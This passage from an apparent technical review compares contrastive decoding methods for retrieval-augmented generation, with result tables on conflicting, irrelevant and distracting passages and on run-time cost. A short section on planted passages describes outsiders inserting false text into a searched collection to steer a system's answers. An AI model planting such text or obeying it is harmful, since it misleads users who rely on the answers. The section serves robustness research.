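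The gate still does better than chance. Jiang and colleagues compared it with three other signals for telling correction from resistance. Checking whether the two top tokens differ was barely better than chance. A threshold on the divergence did somewhat better, and the two signals that compare confidence did best.

The table gives exact match in per cent, with ordinary decoding before the arrow and ARR after it. The last column shows how many of the resistance questions each model answered correctly without a passage.

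| Base model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | Resistance, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 | 91.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 | 94.3 |

ARR scores 16% to 33% on resistance, far above any earlier contrastive method, but it recovers only about a fifth to a third of what the models knew. It also lowers correction scores by two to four points on three of the models. Llama 3 8B improved on correction as well as resistance, probably because it tends to keep generating text after giving the answer and a τ below 1 reduces this. A fixed τ of 0.75 raised the model's correction score to 70.5%.

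On Qwen2.5 7B, the gate with a constant strength of 0.5 averaged 59.9% over the three cases, compared with 54.8% for AdaCAD and 63.3% for the full ARR method. Choosing the direction of the correction therefore accounts for more of ARR's lead over AdaCAD than adjusting its strength does. But the gate with a constant strength scored only 1.1 points above ordinary decoding, which averaged 58.8%.

Whether ARR is worth using depends on how often the passage is wrong. On Mistral 7B, it gains 17.3 points on resistance and loses 3.3 on correction. If we leave agreement aside, it therefore helps overall only when the passage is wrong in more than about 16% of the cases where exactly one source is right. This break-even point is about 20% for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% for Llama 2 13B. It rises to about 63% for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, where ARR gains 10.5 points on resistance and loses 17.8 on correction.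 A curated collection of manuals probably has an error rate below most of these thresholds, but an open web search may not.

### Passages that don't contain the answer

A search system often returns text on the right subject that lacks the answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, expected such a passage to make the model less certain, and a useful one to make it more certain. Their method, ACD, compares the entropies of the two distributions:

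softmax[ z_0 + α(z_c − z_0) ], where α = H(p_0) / [H(p_0) + H(p_c)]

ACD's strength α lies between 0 and 1, so ACD interpolates between the model's predictions with and without the passage. It therefore can't correct a near miss, where the passage makes the right answer more likely but not quite the most likely. In the contradiction case, the entropy is 0.61 without the passage and 0.94 with it, which gives an α of 0.39 and raises the probability of "Two" to 73%. ECD later used the same form with other measures of uncertainty.

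The researchers gave four base models the top Wikipedia search result for each question and separated the passages that contained the answer from those that didn't. The table shows Llama 3 8B's exact-match scores, averaged over TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

| Decoding | All questions | Passage has the answer | Passage lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40.9 | – | – |
| Ordinary, with passage | 44.8 | 77.7 | 19.7 |
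| CAD | 38.2 | 69.2 | 14.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues' rule, variable α | 45.4 | 73.1 | 24.1 |
| ACD | 48.4 | 78.6 | 25.4 |

The model did worse with CAD than with no passage at all. Bad passages were not the only cause, since CAD also lost 8.5 points when the passage contained the answer. ACD gained nearly six points on passages that lacked the answer.

Kim and colleagues tested whether α tracks passage quality in Llama 2 7B, using questions the model could answer alone but whose passage was useless, and questions it couldn't answer alone but whose passage was good. The value of α at the first token separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80. These are the easiest cases to separate, because in each one only the model or only the passage could supply the answer. On NQ-Swap, ACD roughly matched ordinary decoding.

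Sometimes neither source has the answer, and the model should decline. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, added a third prediction for this, made under an instruction that tells the model to abstain if it doesn't know. The output is

w_p·z_0 + w_c·z_c + (1 − w_p − w_c)·z_a

where z_a is the prediction under the abstention instruction. To set the weights, the method compares the entropy of each prediction with its entropy when placeholders replace the question and passage. Let r_p and r_c be the relative falls in entropy that the real question and passage bring about. Then

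w_p = r_p² / (r_p + r_c) and w_c = r_c² / (r_p + r_c)

If r_p is 0.9 and r_c is 0.1, memory gets a weight of 0.81, the passage 0.01 and abstention 0.18. If both are 0.1, abstention gets a weight of 0.9. The published formula subtracts the entropies in the opposite order, which would give a confident prediction no weight, so the order is probably a misprint.

The test paired questions whose answers a model did or didn't know with relevant or irrelevant passages. One of the four combinations was unanswerable, because the model didn't know the answer and the passage was irrelevant. The table shows F1 scores on Natural Questions, averaged over four instruction-trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

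| Method | Answering | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 57.1 | 0.7 |
| CAD | 52.7 | 1.0 |
| ACD | 67.8 | 0.3 |
| Abstention instruction alone | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive decoding with abstention | 69.3 | 51.7 |

The instruction alone accounts for nearly all of the abstaining. The weights mainly keep the instruction from making the model refuse questions it could answer. Kim and colleagues assumed that passages are factual and vary only in relevance. A false but clear passage would probably lower the entropy and receive a high weight.

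### Documents that contradict each other

When retrieved documents disagree, a contrast with memory is of little use, because the error lies in choosing among the documents. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, contrast the documents with one another. Before generation, their method asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, and takes the probability of "yes" as the document's confidence, q. At each token, the method also computes a token confidence, c, which is high when that document alone gives a clear next token. The document with the highest sum of q and c becomes the positive one and the document with the lowest becomes the negative one. The output is

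z_all + ε(z₊ − z₋)

where z_all comes from the prompt with all documents, and ε is the gap between the two sums, capped at 1.

Their test, DRQA, uses the invented company facts mentioned above. One question is about a supermarket's current rate of food-waste reduction. Each set of documents includes one correct document and others that are outdated, false or irrelevant. The outdated ones date from six months to three years earlier and are not labelled as old. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

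| Model | Documents | Ordinary | CAD | Dual-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 5 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 21.5 |
| Phi-3 medium 14B | 5 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Phi-3 medium 14B | 10 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

CAD changed almost nothing, as one would expect when memory is empty. The dual-confidence method helped, but every score stayed below 22%.

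In an ablation on Qwen3.5 2B with five documents, choosing documents by q alone scored about the same as the full method. Choosing by token confidence alone lowered the score by 6.3 points, compared with 3.9 for choosing at random. A misleading document can thus make the model very confident in its next token. But q can also favour a false document, since that too can appear to answer the question. The method's gain therefore probably comes mostly from discounting irrelevant documents, and less from distinguishing true figures from false or outdated ones.

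### Steering towards the passage makes distractors more harmful

The side effects also occur outside contrastive decoding. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They derived the vectors from 256 NQ-Swap examples in which the desired answer came from the altered passage. They also included questions without a passage, paired with the true answer, so that steering would preserve the model's memorised knowledge.

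They then tested 500 questions in each of three conditions: with an altered passage, with no passage, and with a distractor, which is a passage on the same subject that doesn't answer the question. For example, if the question asks who won the 1994 college basketball championship, the distractor names the 1996 winner. The table gives the proportion of wanted answers before and after steering with the simplest method, the difference between average hidden states. The wanted answer is the passage's answer in the first condition and the true answer in the other two.

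| Instruction-trained model | Altered passage | No passage | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

Four other steering methods gave similar results, each lowering accuracy on distractors by 0.10 to 0.25. Testing only without passages would have missed this damage, because the models still recalled the facts in that setting. The steered models seem to have learned to favour text in the prompt over memorised knowledge, whether or not the text answers the question. None of the training examples contained a distractor, and Goyal and Daumé did not test whether including some would prevent the harm.

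### Planted passages

If outsiders can add text to the collection a RAG system searches, they can influence the system's answers without access to the model. Any method that amplifies retrieved text increases that influence. AdaCAD offers little protection, because a clear, specific false statement can produce a large divergence and therefore a stronger contrast.

Models can already do badly when the retrieved passage is wrong, even without a method that makes them favour it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and supplied the misconception as the retrieved passage. The model answered 15.0% correctly. This is a worst case, with one maximally misleading passage per question. The experiment had no control without a passage, so it doesn't show how many answers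 the passage changed.

Chen and colleagues also tested a prompt that asks the model to give the passage's answer and its own, identify the claim on which they differ, and then decide. This raised accuracy to 62.0% on the misconceptions. On 2,250 questions whose passages a model had altered, it scored 78.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary RAG and 73.5% for a simple instruction to override the passage when it contradicts established facts. But on the unaltered passages, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, a loss that defenders of vetted documents object to.

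Training can reduce this trade-off. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for answering correctly with and without a passage, and for keeping a correct memorised answer when the prompt contains a misleading passage. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, averaged over three question sets derived from ConFiQA. CK-PLUG is a decoding method that adjusts token probabilities where it detects a conflict.

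| Method | Correct passages | Wrong passages |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary RAG | 68.8 | 10.9 |
| CK-PLUG | 70.0 | 9.2 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with passages | 78.3 | 24.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 |

CK-PLUG did no better than ordinary RAG on wrong passages. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 36.9% on them, more than triple ordinary RAG's score, and also improved on ordinary RAG when the passages were correct. The 36.9% is higher than the untrained model's score from memory alone, so training probably improved recall as well as judgement. The training data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong passages. In a further run with only 1% wrong passages, Knowledgeable-R1 was still more robust to them than standard reinforcement learning.

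## Whether the gains hold across tests and models

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method, choosing the competitors and prompts themselves. Gains are easier to trust when one team runs several methods under the same conditions, as three sets of experiments do. Their results for contrastive decoding differ sharply. In one, CAD gains far more on passages that contradict the model's memorised knowledge than it loses elsewhere, while in another it halves a model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

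None of the three teams is entirely neutral. Two were introducing their own methods, and a lead researcher on the third had also developed ACD, one of the methods it tested.

### CUB: one score for three kinds of passage

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models. The techniques were PH3 in both directions, the contrastive decoders COIECD and ACD, fine-tuning, a choice among 12 prompts, and a multi-agent procedure in which the model separately judges whether the passage is relevant and whether its answer follows the passage. The paper did not test CAD or AdaCAD. The models were GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, Cohere's Command A, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

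The questions came from three sources:

- CounterFact, with one-sentence passages such as "The White Stripes originated in Bristol". About 80% of the questions concern capitals.
- Natural Questions, with Wikipedia paragraphs.
- DRUID, a fact-checking set in which the model decides whether evidence from the web supports a claim.

Each source has gold passages (relevant and giving the right answer), conflicting passages (contradicting the model's memory), and irrelevant passages. For Natural Questions, the irrelevant passage is the most closely related other paragraph on the same Wikipedia page.

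The main measure is the binary context utilisation score (BCU). For a gold or conflicting passage, it is 1 if the model predicts the token the passage supports, and 0 otherwise. For an irrelevant passage, it is 1 if the model predicts the same token as it did without a passage.

Under this definition, the score compares single tokens, so it doesn't detect when an answer runs on or stops early. With irrelevant passages, it also rewards a model for repeating its memorised answer, even if that answer is wrong.

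Hagström and colleagues chose each method's settings on 198 separate examples per source. The table shows average BCU, in per cent, for the six open models on which they ran both PH3 and COIECD. Every method scored at least 97 on gold CounterFact passages.

| Method | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, gold | Natural Questions, conflicting | Natural Questions, irrelevant |
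|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 50 | 84 | 60 | 53 | 23 |
| PH3 towards the passage | 85 | 50 | 59 | 52 | 21 |
| PH3 towards memory | 31 | 84 | 50 | 43 | 23 |
| COIECD | 41 | 83 | 60 | 52 | 26 |
| ACD | 15 | 93 | 56 | 48 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning | 75 | 84 | 59 | 53 | 30 |
| Choice of prompt | 97 | 74 | 63 | 55 | 25 |

On CounterFact, removing memory heads with PH3 made all six models follow conflicting passages more often, but it also made them copy from sentences unrelated to the question. On Natural Questions, only Pythia followed conflicting passages more often, by 2.4 points, and the other five models lost up to 2.9 points. On DRUID, the base versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B gained more than 26 points on conflicting passages but lost 21 and 8 points on gold ones.

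COIECD's effect depended on the strength, α, chosen in tuning. With α = 1 it decodes non-conflicting tokens normally, but with a lower α it blends the passage with memory. This probably explains why COIECD left every score of the 7-billion-parameter base Qwen unchanged but cut the 1.5-billion-parameter version's score on conflicting CounterFact passages from 53.1 to 1.2. If the tuning data include enough irrelevant passages, a method designed to make models follow passages can make them rely more on memory instead.

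ACD's 17-point gain on irrelevant Natural Questions passages mostly reflects how the score is defined. When Hagström and colleagues counted correct answers instead, the same six models averaged 32.6% with ordinary decoding and 35.2% with ACD. ACD mainly returned the models to the answers they would have given without a passage, which were often wrong. Some of the "irrelevant" passages may also have been relevant, since on 244 of these questions, 14% of the total, at least five of nine models switched to the right answer after reading the passage.

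### Why gains on simple tests are inflated

Changing the prompt made models follow conflicting CounterFact passages more often than any change to their internals or probabilities did. GPT-4.1 mini followed these passages 2.6% of the time with the default prompt and 100% with the selected prompt. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 32B rose from 4.9% to 95.3%. On Natural Questions, where the default prompt was already reasonable, the selected prompt lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on conflicting passages from 54.7% to 47.0%.

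The default prompts explain much of this difference. The CounterFact prompt, which followed earlier work, contained only the passage and an unfinished sentence, while the prompts for Natural Questions and DRUID included instructions and examples. Hagström and colleagues therefore ask whether some techniques only compensate for poor prompting. PH3's original results are consistent with that possibility, since telling the model to use the context came within four points of removing heads.

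Base and instruction-trained models also respond differently to a bare prompt. With the default CounterFact prompt, the base version of Qwen2.5 32B followed conflicting passages 77.6% of the time, and the instruction-trained version 4.9%. But on DRUID, instruction training was associated with higher scores on conflicting passages. A method can therefore appear to gain a lot on one version of a model and nothing on the other simply because their baseline scores differ.

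No technique was clearly better than ordinary decoding on Natural Questions or DRUID when scores were averaged over the three kinds of passage. Prompting and the multi-agent procedure avoided the largest losses but also involved a trade-off. On Natural Questions, the multi-agent procedure raised GPT-4.1's score on irrelevant passages from 52.2% to 76.0% but lowered it on conflicting ones from 54.2% to 45.7%.

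### Eight baselines on six instruction-trained models

Lee and colleagues' Accept-or-Repair paper and Lee, Park and Lim's FCD paper, from October and November 2026, share the same baseline runs, so they count as one experiment. The models were the four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each method was run three times on the same 724 to 800 questions per test, with shared random numbers so that two methods with identical predictions would produce identical answers. The models were prompted to answer in a few words at most, or with a single letter on FaithEval.

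The table shows the change in points from ordinary sampling. Scores are token F1, except on FaithEval, where they are accuracy. The strict prompt is an instruction to use only the passage, even if it contradicts the model's memorised knowledge.

| Method | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | Counterfactual average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +5.5 | +10.1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +4.5 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +0.1 |
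| COIECD | +5.3 | +10.1 | +7.7 | −1.9 |
| No-Worse CAD | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Contrast with another passage | +4.1 | +7.5 | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Contrast with the opposite instruction | +7.4 | +4.2 | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Strict prompt | +3.4 | +1.2 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Strict prompt with CAD | +7.8 | +11.5 | +9.6 | −3.6 |

The new methods themselves, Accept-or-Repair and FCD, were the only ones in these experiments with clear gains on both kinds of passage.

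CAD's gain on counterfactual passages was fairly large. Going by these averages, CAD improves on ordinary sampling if more than about 21% of passages contradict the model's memory, and on the strict prompt if more than about 27% do. Using CAD and the strict prompt together gives nearly the sum of their separate gains, so CAD's contrast has an effect that the instruction does not.

The strict prompt did better on data the researchers had not used to choose settings. On the counterfactual parts of ConFiQA, it scored 66.7, CAD 66.6 and sampling 63.1. On ordinary passages from ConFiQA, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of school science questions, the strict prompt and sampling both scored 83.7, while CAD scored 81.9. CAD and the strict prompt also tied on the main tests when Lee and colleagues left out FaithEval, a multiple-choice test, so much of CAD's lead over this one-line instruction comes from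 that test.

No-Worse CAD barely changed anything. In a check on Qwen3 8B, the contrastive decoder chose at most 0.5% of the tokens on any test.

### How much the strength matters

The same experiments include a range of strengths for each method. For CAD, the test results were:

| Strength α | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
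| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 |

At a strength of 0.5, half the usual, CAD keeps three-quarters of its gain and loses almost nothing on ordinary passages. On the development questions, strengths of 0.5 and 1 gave average gains of 2.67 and 2.66 points. Lee and colleagues used 1 because their rule was to keep the original paper's recommended value whenever it came within 0.1 points of the best. The 2.1-point loss usually quoted for CAD therefore depends partly on that rule.

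The contrast strength α also explains why COIECD and CAD look almost identical in these runs. COIECD did best on the development questions with α = 2. At that setting, a token that COIECD classes as non-conflicting gets twice the contextual log-probability minus the prior log-probability, which is CAD's score with α = 1, so the sorting of tokens makes little difference. With the published α = 1, COIECD gained 1.9 points on counterfactual passages and 0.2 on ordinary ones. With α = 0.5, it lost 22.8 points on counterfactual passages and 4.3 on ordinary ones, because it then blended most predictions with memory.

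### Results on other models

Even among the six main models, CAD's gains on counterfactual passages ranged from 2.6 points for Qwen3 1.7B to 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. On ordinary passages, Llama had the largest loss, about 6 points, while Mistral 7B gained half a point.

Lee and colleagues then ran the methods on four more instruction-trained models. The table gives the mean of the counterfactual and ordinary averages.

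| Method | Six main models | OLMo 2 13B | Yi 1.5 9B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 67.5 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 72.3 | 68.9 |
| CAD | 70.3 | 60.1 | 64.2 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| AdaCAD | 69.1 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 74.0 | 71.6 |
| COIECD | 70.4 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Contrast with the opposite instruction | 70.4 | 64.3 | 56.1 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Strict prompt | 68.6 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 73.4 |

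CAD's advantage on the six main models doesn't reliably carry over to others. CAD lost 8.5 points on OLMo 2 and 3.7 on Yi, and had no net effect on Llama 3.1 70B, where the strict prompt gained 4.5. It still had a net gain on Qwen3 32B, but only because a 9.8-point gain on counterfactual passages outweighed a 5.6-point loss on ordinary ones, according to Lee, Park and Lim.

AdaCAD and the strict prompt never scored more than about half a point below sampling in this table. That is probably more useful than a higher average to someone who can't test a method on their own model first.

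### When CAD halves accuracy on ordinary questions

In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues found much larger losses. They gave models the passage that Natural Questions supplies with each question, so the passages contained the answer. With CAD, exact match for base Llama 3 8B fell from 31.61% to 14.76%. The table shows Natural Questions scores for four base models and their instruction-trained versions, with greedy decoding before each arrow and CAD after it.

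| Model | Base, exact match | Base, token F1 | Instruction-trained, exact match | Instruction-trained, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.6 → 14.8 | 47.7 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 21.2 | 50.8 → 41.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 15.8 | 50.3 → 22.8 | 35.5 → 26.1 | 53.3 → 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 → 21.9 | 70.9 → 33.0 | 0.9 → 4.6 | 18.2 → 20.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5 → 30.4 | 59.6 → 48.1 | 20.6 → 13.9 | 41.4 → 33.3 |

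The other question sets showed the same pattern. On TriviaQA, the base Llama 3 8B fell from 54.4% to 18.6% and the base Qwen2.5 7B from 39.2% to 7.0%.

AdaCAD reduced accuracy far less. Its exact match on Natural Questions was within 3.3 points of greedy decoding for all four base models, and slightly above it for Llama 2 13B. The two sets of experiments agree closely only on this point. ARR, which Jiang and colleagues designed to resist false passages, was less consistent. On Natural Questions, it raised exact match by 4.8 points for the base Llama 3 8B and lowered it by 12 points for the base Qwen2.5 7B.

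### Why the results disagree

Jiang and colleagues found that CAD lost 16 to 38 points on Natural Questions with base models, while Lee and colleagues found an average loss of 2.1 points on ordinary passages. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap, though some turn out to matter little.

Both teams used α = 1 for CAD, so contrast strength can't explain why their CAD results differ. Lowering α didn't prevent losses in every model. When the base Llama 3 8B knew the answer and the passage confirmed it, exact match was 64.8% with greedy decoding, 41.5% with α = 0.25 and 30.5% with α = 0.5. The instruction-trained models lost almost nothing on ordinary passages at those strengths. Contrast strength does explain why COIECD's results differ between the two papers, since Jiang and colleagues kept its published value.

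The choice of scoring measure makes far too little difference to explain the gap between Jiang and colleagues' results and those of the other experiments. Exact match is stricter than F1, but the two fell by nearly the same amount in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where Llama 3 8B lost 16.9 points on each. In the other experiments, CAD lost 2.8 points on ordinary passages under exact match and 2.1 under the main scores.

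Jiang and colleagues decoded greedily, while the Lee papers mainly used sampling. Lee, Park and Lim repeated their comparison with greedy decoding on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. CAD gained 9.9 points on counterfactual passages and lost 3.3 on ordinary ones. Both changes were close to those with sampling on the same two models.

*Instruction training* explains part of the difference. CAD's loss on Natural Questions shrank from 16.9 to 9.9 points for Llama 3 8B and from 23.4 to 9.3 points for Mistral 7B when Jiang and colleagues used the instruction-trained versions. But these losses are still several times larger than the average in the Lee papers. On TriviaQA, the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B fell from 37.0% to 8.9% with CAD.

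Answer length is the most likely cause of most of the remaining gap. Jiang and colleagues told the model to answer using only the references, but they didn't ask for a short answer, and they stopped each answer after 32 tokens. In the Lee papers, the prompts asked for a few words at most, both with and without the passage, which probably kept CAD from distorting answer length.

Both scores are lower for long answers, even correct ones. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B explained its answers in full sentences, so its exact match on Natural Questions was 0.9% even under ordinary decoding.

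Baseline scores also suggest that the prompts produced different kinds of answers. With ordinary decoding, the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B reached an F1 of 50.8 on Natural Questions in Jiang and colleagues' tests, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4 on ordinary Natural Questions passages in the Lee papers. The models differ, and the Lee papers include only questions with a named entity or similar answer, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points.

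Results from tests in which answer length can't affect the score suggest the same thing. CAD's largest gain in the Lee papers was on FaithEval, where the answer is a single letter. In CUB, which scores one token, COIECD did not change the average on gold Natural Questions passages, although Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered exact match on Natural Questions by 1.6 to 9.4 points for all four base models. CUB tuned COIECD separately, which may also have contributed to that difference.

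No team varied only the length instruction, so the explanation remains an inference. It also doesn't cover every loss. Llama 3.1 8B gave short answers in the Lee papers and still fell from 79.4 to 68.4 on ordinary Natural Questions passages, while its SQuAD score barely changed. That loss looks more like the problem described earlier, in which CAD penalises answers the model already gives without the passage.

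CAD does not always hurt base models either. Those that Shi and colleagues tested did better with CAD on the original Natural Questions passages, probably because ordinary decoding answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. Whether CAD helps or hurts can evidently depend on the prompt, the model's reading ability and the way answers end.

### What these comparisons leave out

CUB scores one token, Jiang and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens, and the main tests in the Lee papers stopped at 48, so these tests don't show how the methods perform on long answers. Contrastive decoding could behave differently on essays and reports because its two streams, one with the retrieved passage and one without, continue the same text. Suppose a model has written that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and is about to give the number of wins. The stream without the passage can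 now read those years in the answer, so it may also predict "three", leaving little for the contrast to correct. The contrast would still affect other choices, such as when to end a paragraph.

CUB gives the model one passage at a time, but in the Lee papers HotpotQA questions came with up to ten paragraphs. CAD lowered the HotpotQA score from 63.5 to 60.8. Lee and colleagues also tested prompts with distractors taken from four other questions. Averaged over the two kinds of passage, CAD then scored 63.6 and sampling 63.3, a lead of 0.3 points compared with 2.9 on the main prompts. The opposite-instruction contrast scored 66.2 and kept most of its lead. These distractors didn't contradict the right passage, and contradictory passages are the harder problem in real searches.

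Hagström and colleagues left out reasoning models so that every technique would run on the same kind of model, and the Lee papers switched off Qwen3's thinking mode. Reasoning models write long texts before they answer, so the point about long answers applies even more strongly to them. They may quote the passage in their reasoning and resolve the conflict without these techniques. Applying contrastive decoding to every token of that reasoning could also lengthen it or cut it short.

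Llama 3.1 70B is the largest model on which any of these teams ran contrastive decoding. Hagström and colleagues tested Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, and two GPT-4.1 models through commercial interfaces, but only with prompting and the multi-agent procedure. Their results show how well larger models follow passages, but not what CAD or AdaCAD would add.

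## What the methods cost to run

Published figures for CAD's resource use range from 1.18 to 1.90 times that of ordinary decoding. The lowest and highest figures can both be right because the researchers counted different things and tested answers of different lengths.

### Tokens, passes, time and memory

Four quantities describe what a method costs:

- *Tokens processed* are all the prompt and answer tokens that the network reads, added up over every stream.
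- *Forward passes per generated token* show how often the network has to run before the program can choose one token.
- *Waiting time* is what the user notices. It depends on the hardware and on whether streams run side by side.
- *Memory* has to hold the model's weights and a cache for every stream.

Suppose a prompt contains a 2,000-token passage and a 50-token question, and the answer has n tokens. Ordinary decoding processes 2,050 + n tokens. CAD adds a stream for the question alone, here called the contrast stream, which processes another 50 + n. CAD's total relative to ordinary decoding is therefore

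1 + (50 + n) / (2,050 + n)

The ratio is 1.03 for a 10-token answer and 1.22 for a 500-token answer, and it approaches 2 as the answer grows. The number of passes per generated token doubles regardless of answer length.

The increase in waiting time usually lies between these two figures. A GPU can read thousands of prompt tokens in parallel, but it has to write the answer one token at a time. For example, reading the full prompt might take 0.4 seconds, and reading the short question or writing one token might take 0.03 seconds, with the streams running one after another.

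| What the model decodes | Tokens, 10-token answer | Tokens, 500-token answer | Passes per generated token | Time, 10 tokens | Time, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt only | 2,060 | 2,550 | 1 | 0.7 s | 15.4 s |
| Full prompt and question alone (CAD) | 2,120 (1.03×) | 3,100 (1.22×) | 2 | 1.0 s (1.5×) | 30.4 s (2.0×) |
| Full prompt and one contrast prompt of equal length | 4,120 (2×) | 5,100 (2×) | 2 | 1.4 s (2×) | 30.8 s (2×) |
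| Full prompt and two contrast prompts of equal length (FCD) | 6,180 (3×) | 7,650 (3×) | 3 | 2.1 s (3×) | 46.2 s (3×) |

For a short answer, CAD adds little computation because its contrast prompt leaves out the passage. Methods that contrast with another passage or an opposite instruction have to process a second full-length prompt, as do DeCoRe and JuICE, which run the model twice on the same prompt. For a long answer, all these methods take about twice as long as ordinary decoding.

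The two counts can differ even more for methods that compare documents. If the 2,000 tokens consist of five 400-token documents, the dual-confidence method decodes one stream with all the documents and one for each document alone. For a 10-token answer, it processes about 4,360 tokens, 2.1 times the ordinary number, but runs six passes per generated token.

Memory use depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of passes. For every token, Llama 3 8B stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each at all 32 layers, which takes about 131 kilobytes in 16-bit precision. With a 10-token answer, the cache takes 270 megabytes under ordinary decoding, 278 under CAD, 540 with one full-length contrast prompt and 810 under FCD. The weights take 16 gigabytes, so a single user would hardly notice the difference, but it matters on a server that answers many requests at once. On a 24-gigabyte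 card, the 8 gigabytes left after loading the weights hold about 29 ordinary requests of this size, 28 with CAD and 9 with FCD.

### What researchers have measured

Lee and colleagues counted prompt and answer tokens for six models that replied in a few words or a single letter. CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD and No-Worse CAD each used 1.18 times as many tokens as sampling. Contrasting with another passage used 2.00 times as many, and contrasting with the opposite instruction used 2.01 times as many. The strict prompt, which only lengthens the instruction, used 1.03 times as many. The 1.18 ratio implies that the passages were on average roughly four to five times as long as the question, instruction and answer together, so CAD's ratio would be lower with longer documents.

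Accept-or-Repair used an average of only 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, because most questions stopped after the first answer. For a question that goes through every step, the model generates four answers, whose average token counts add up to about 4.4 times that of ordinary sampling. When Lee and colleagues repaired every answer, supported or not, the average rose to 2.71 times. Trying the opposite instruction before CAD raised it from 1.71 to 1.86 times, because more questions then needed the full-length contrast prompt.

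The same researchers timed Qwen3 8B on an A100 GPU, answering 300 questions one at a time with ordinary passages. CAD took 1.32 times as long as sampling and Accept-or-Repair 1.30 times. These times don't match the token counts, partly because the token counts also include counterfactual passages. Accept-or-Repair accepts 82% to 86% of first answers on ordinary passages, but on most FaithEval questions it accepts none and goes on to the repairs, so it would probably take longer when more passages contradict the model's memory. It also can't show any of an answer until the check is complete, which would matter more for long answers.

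Yu and colleagues found larger increases when they timed FIDES and two other decoders. They ran 50 examples one at a time on a single GPU and fixed every answer at 64 tokens. The table gives the average time per generated token in milliseconds, including prompt processing.

| Decoding | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| CAD | 59.6 (1.90×) | 60.2 (1.81×) |
| AdaCAD | 61.2 (1.95×) | 62.1 (1.87×) |
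| FIDES | 64.5 (2.05×) | 66.9 (2.02×) |

Answer length probably explains most of the gap between 1.32 and 1.81 for CAD on Qwen3 8B. With 64-token answers, the GPU spends most of its time generating tokens, and CAD runs the model twice for each one. The conflict signals add little time by comparison. Computing AdaCAD's divergence added 1.5 to 2 milliseconds per token to CAD, and the internal signals that FIDES adds made it 8% to 11% slower than CAD.

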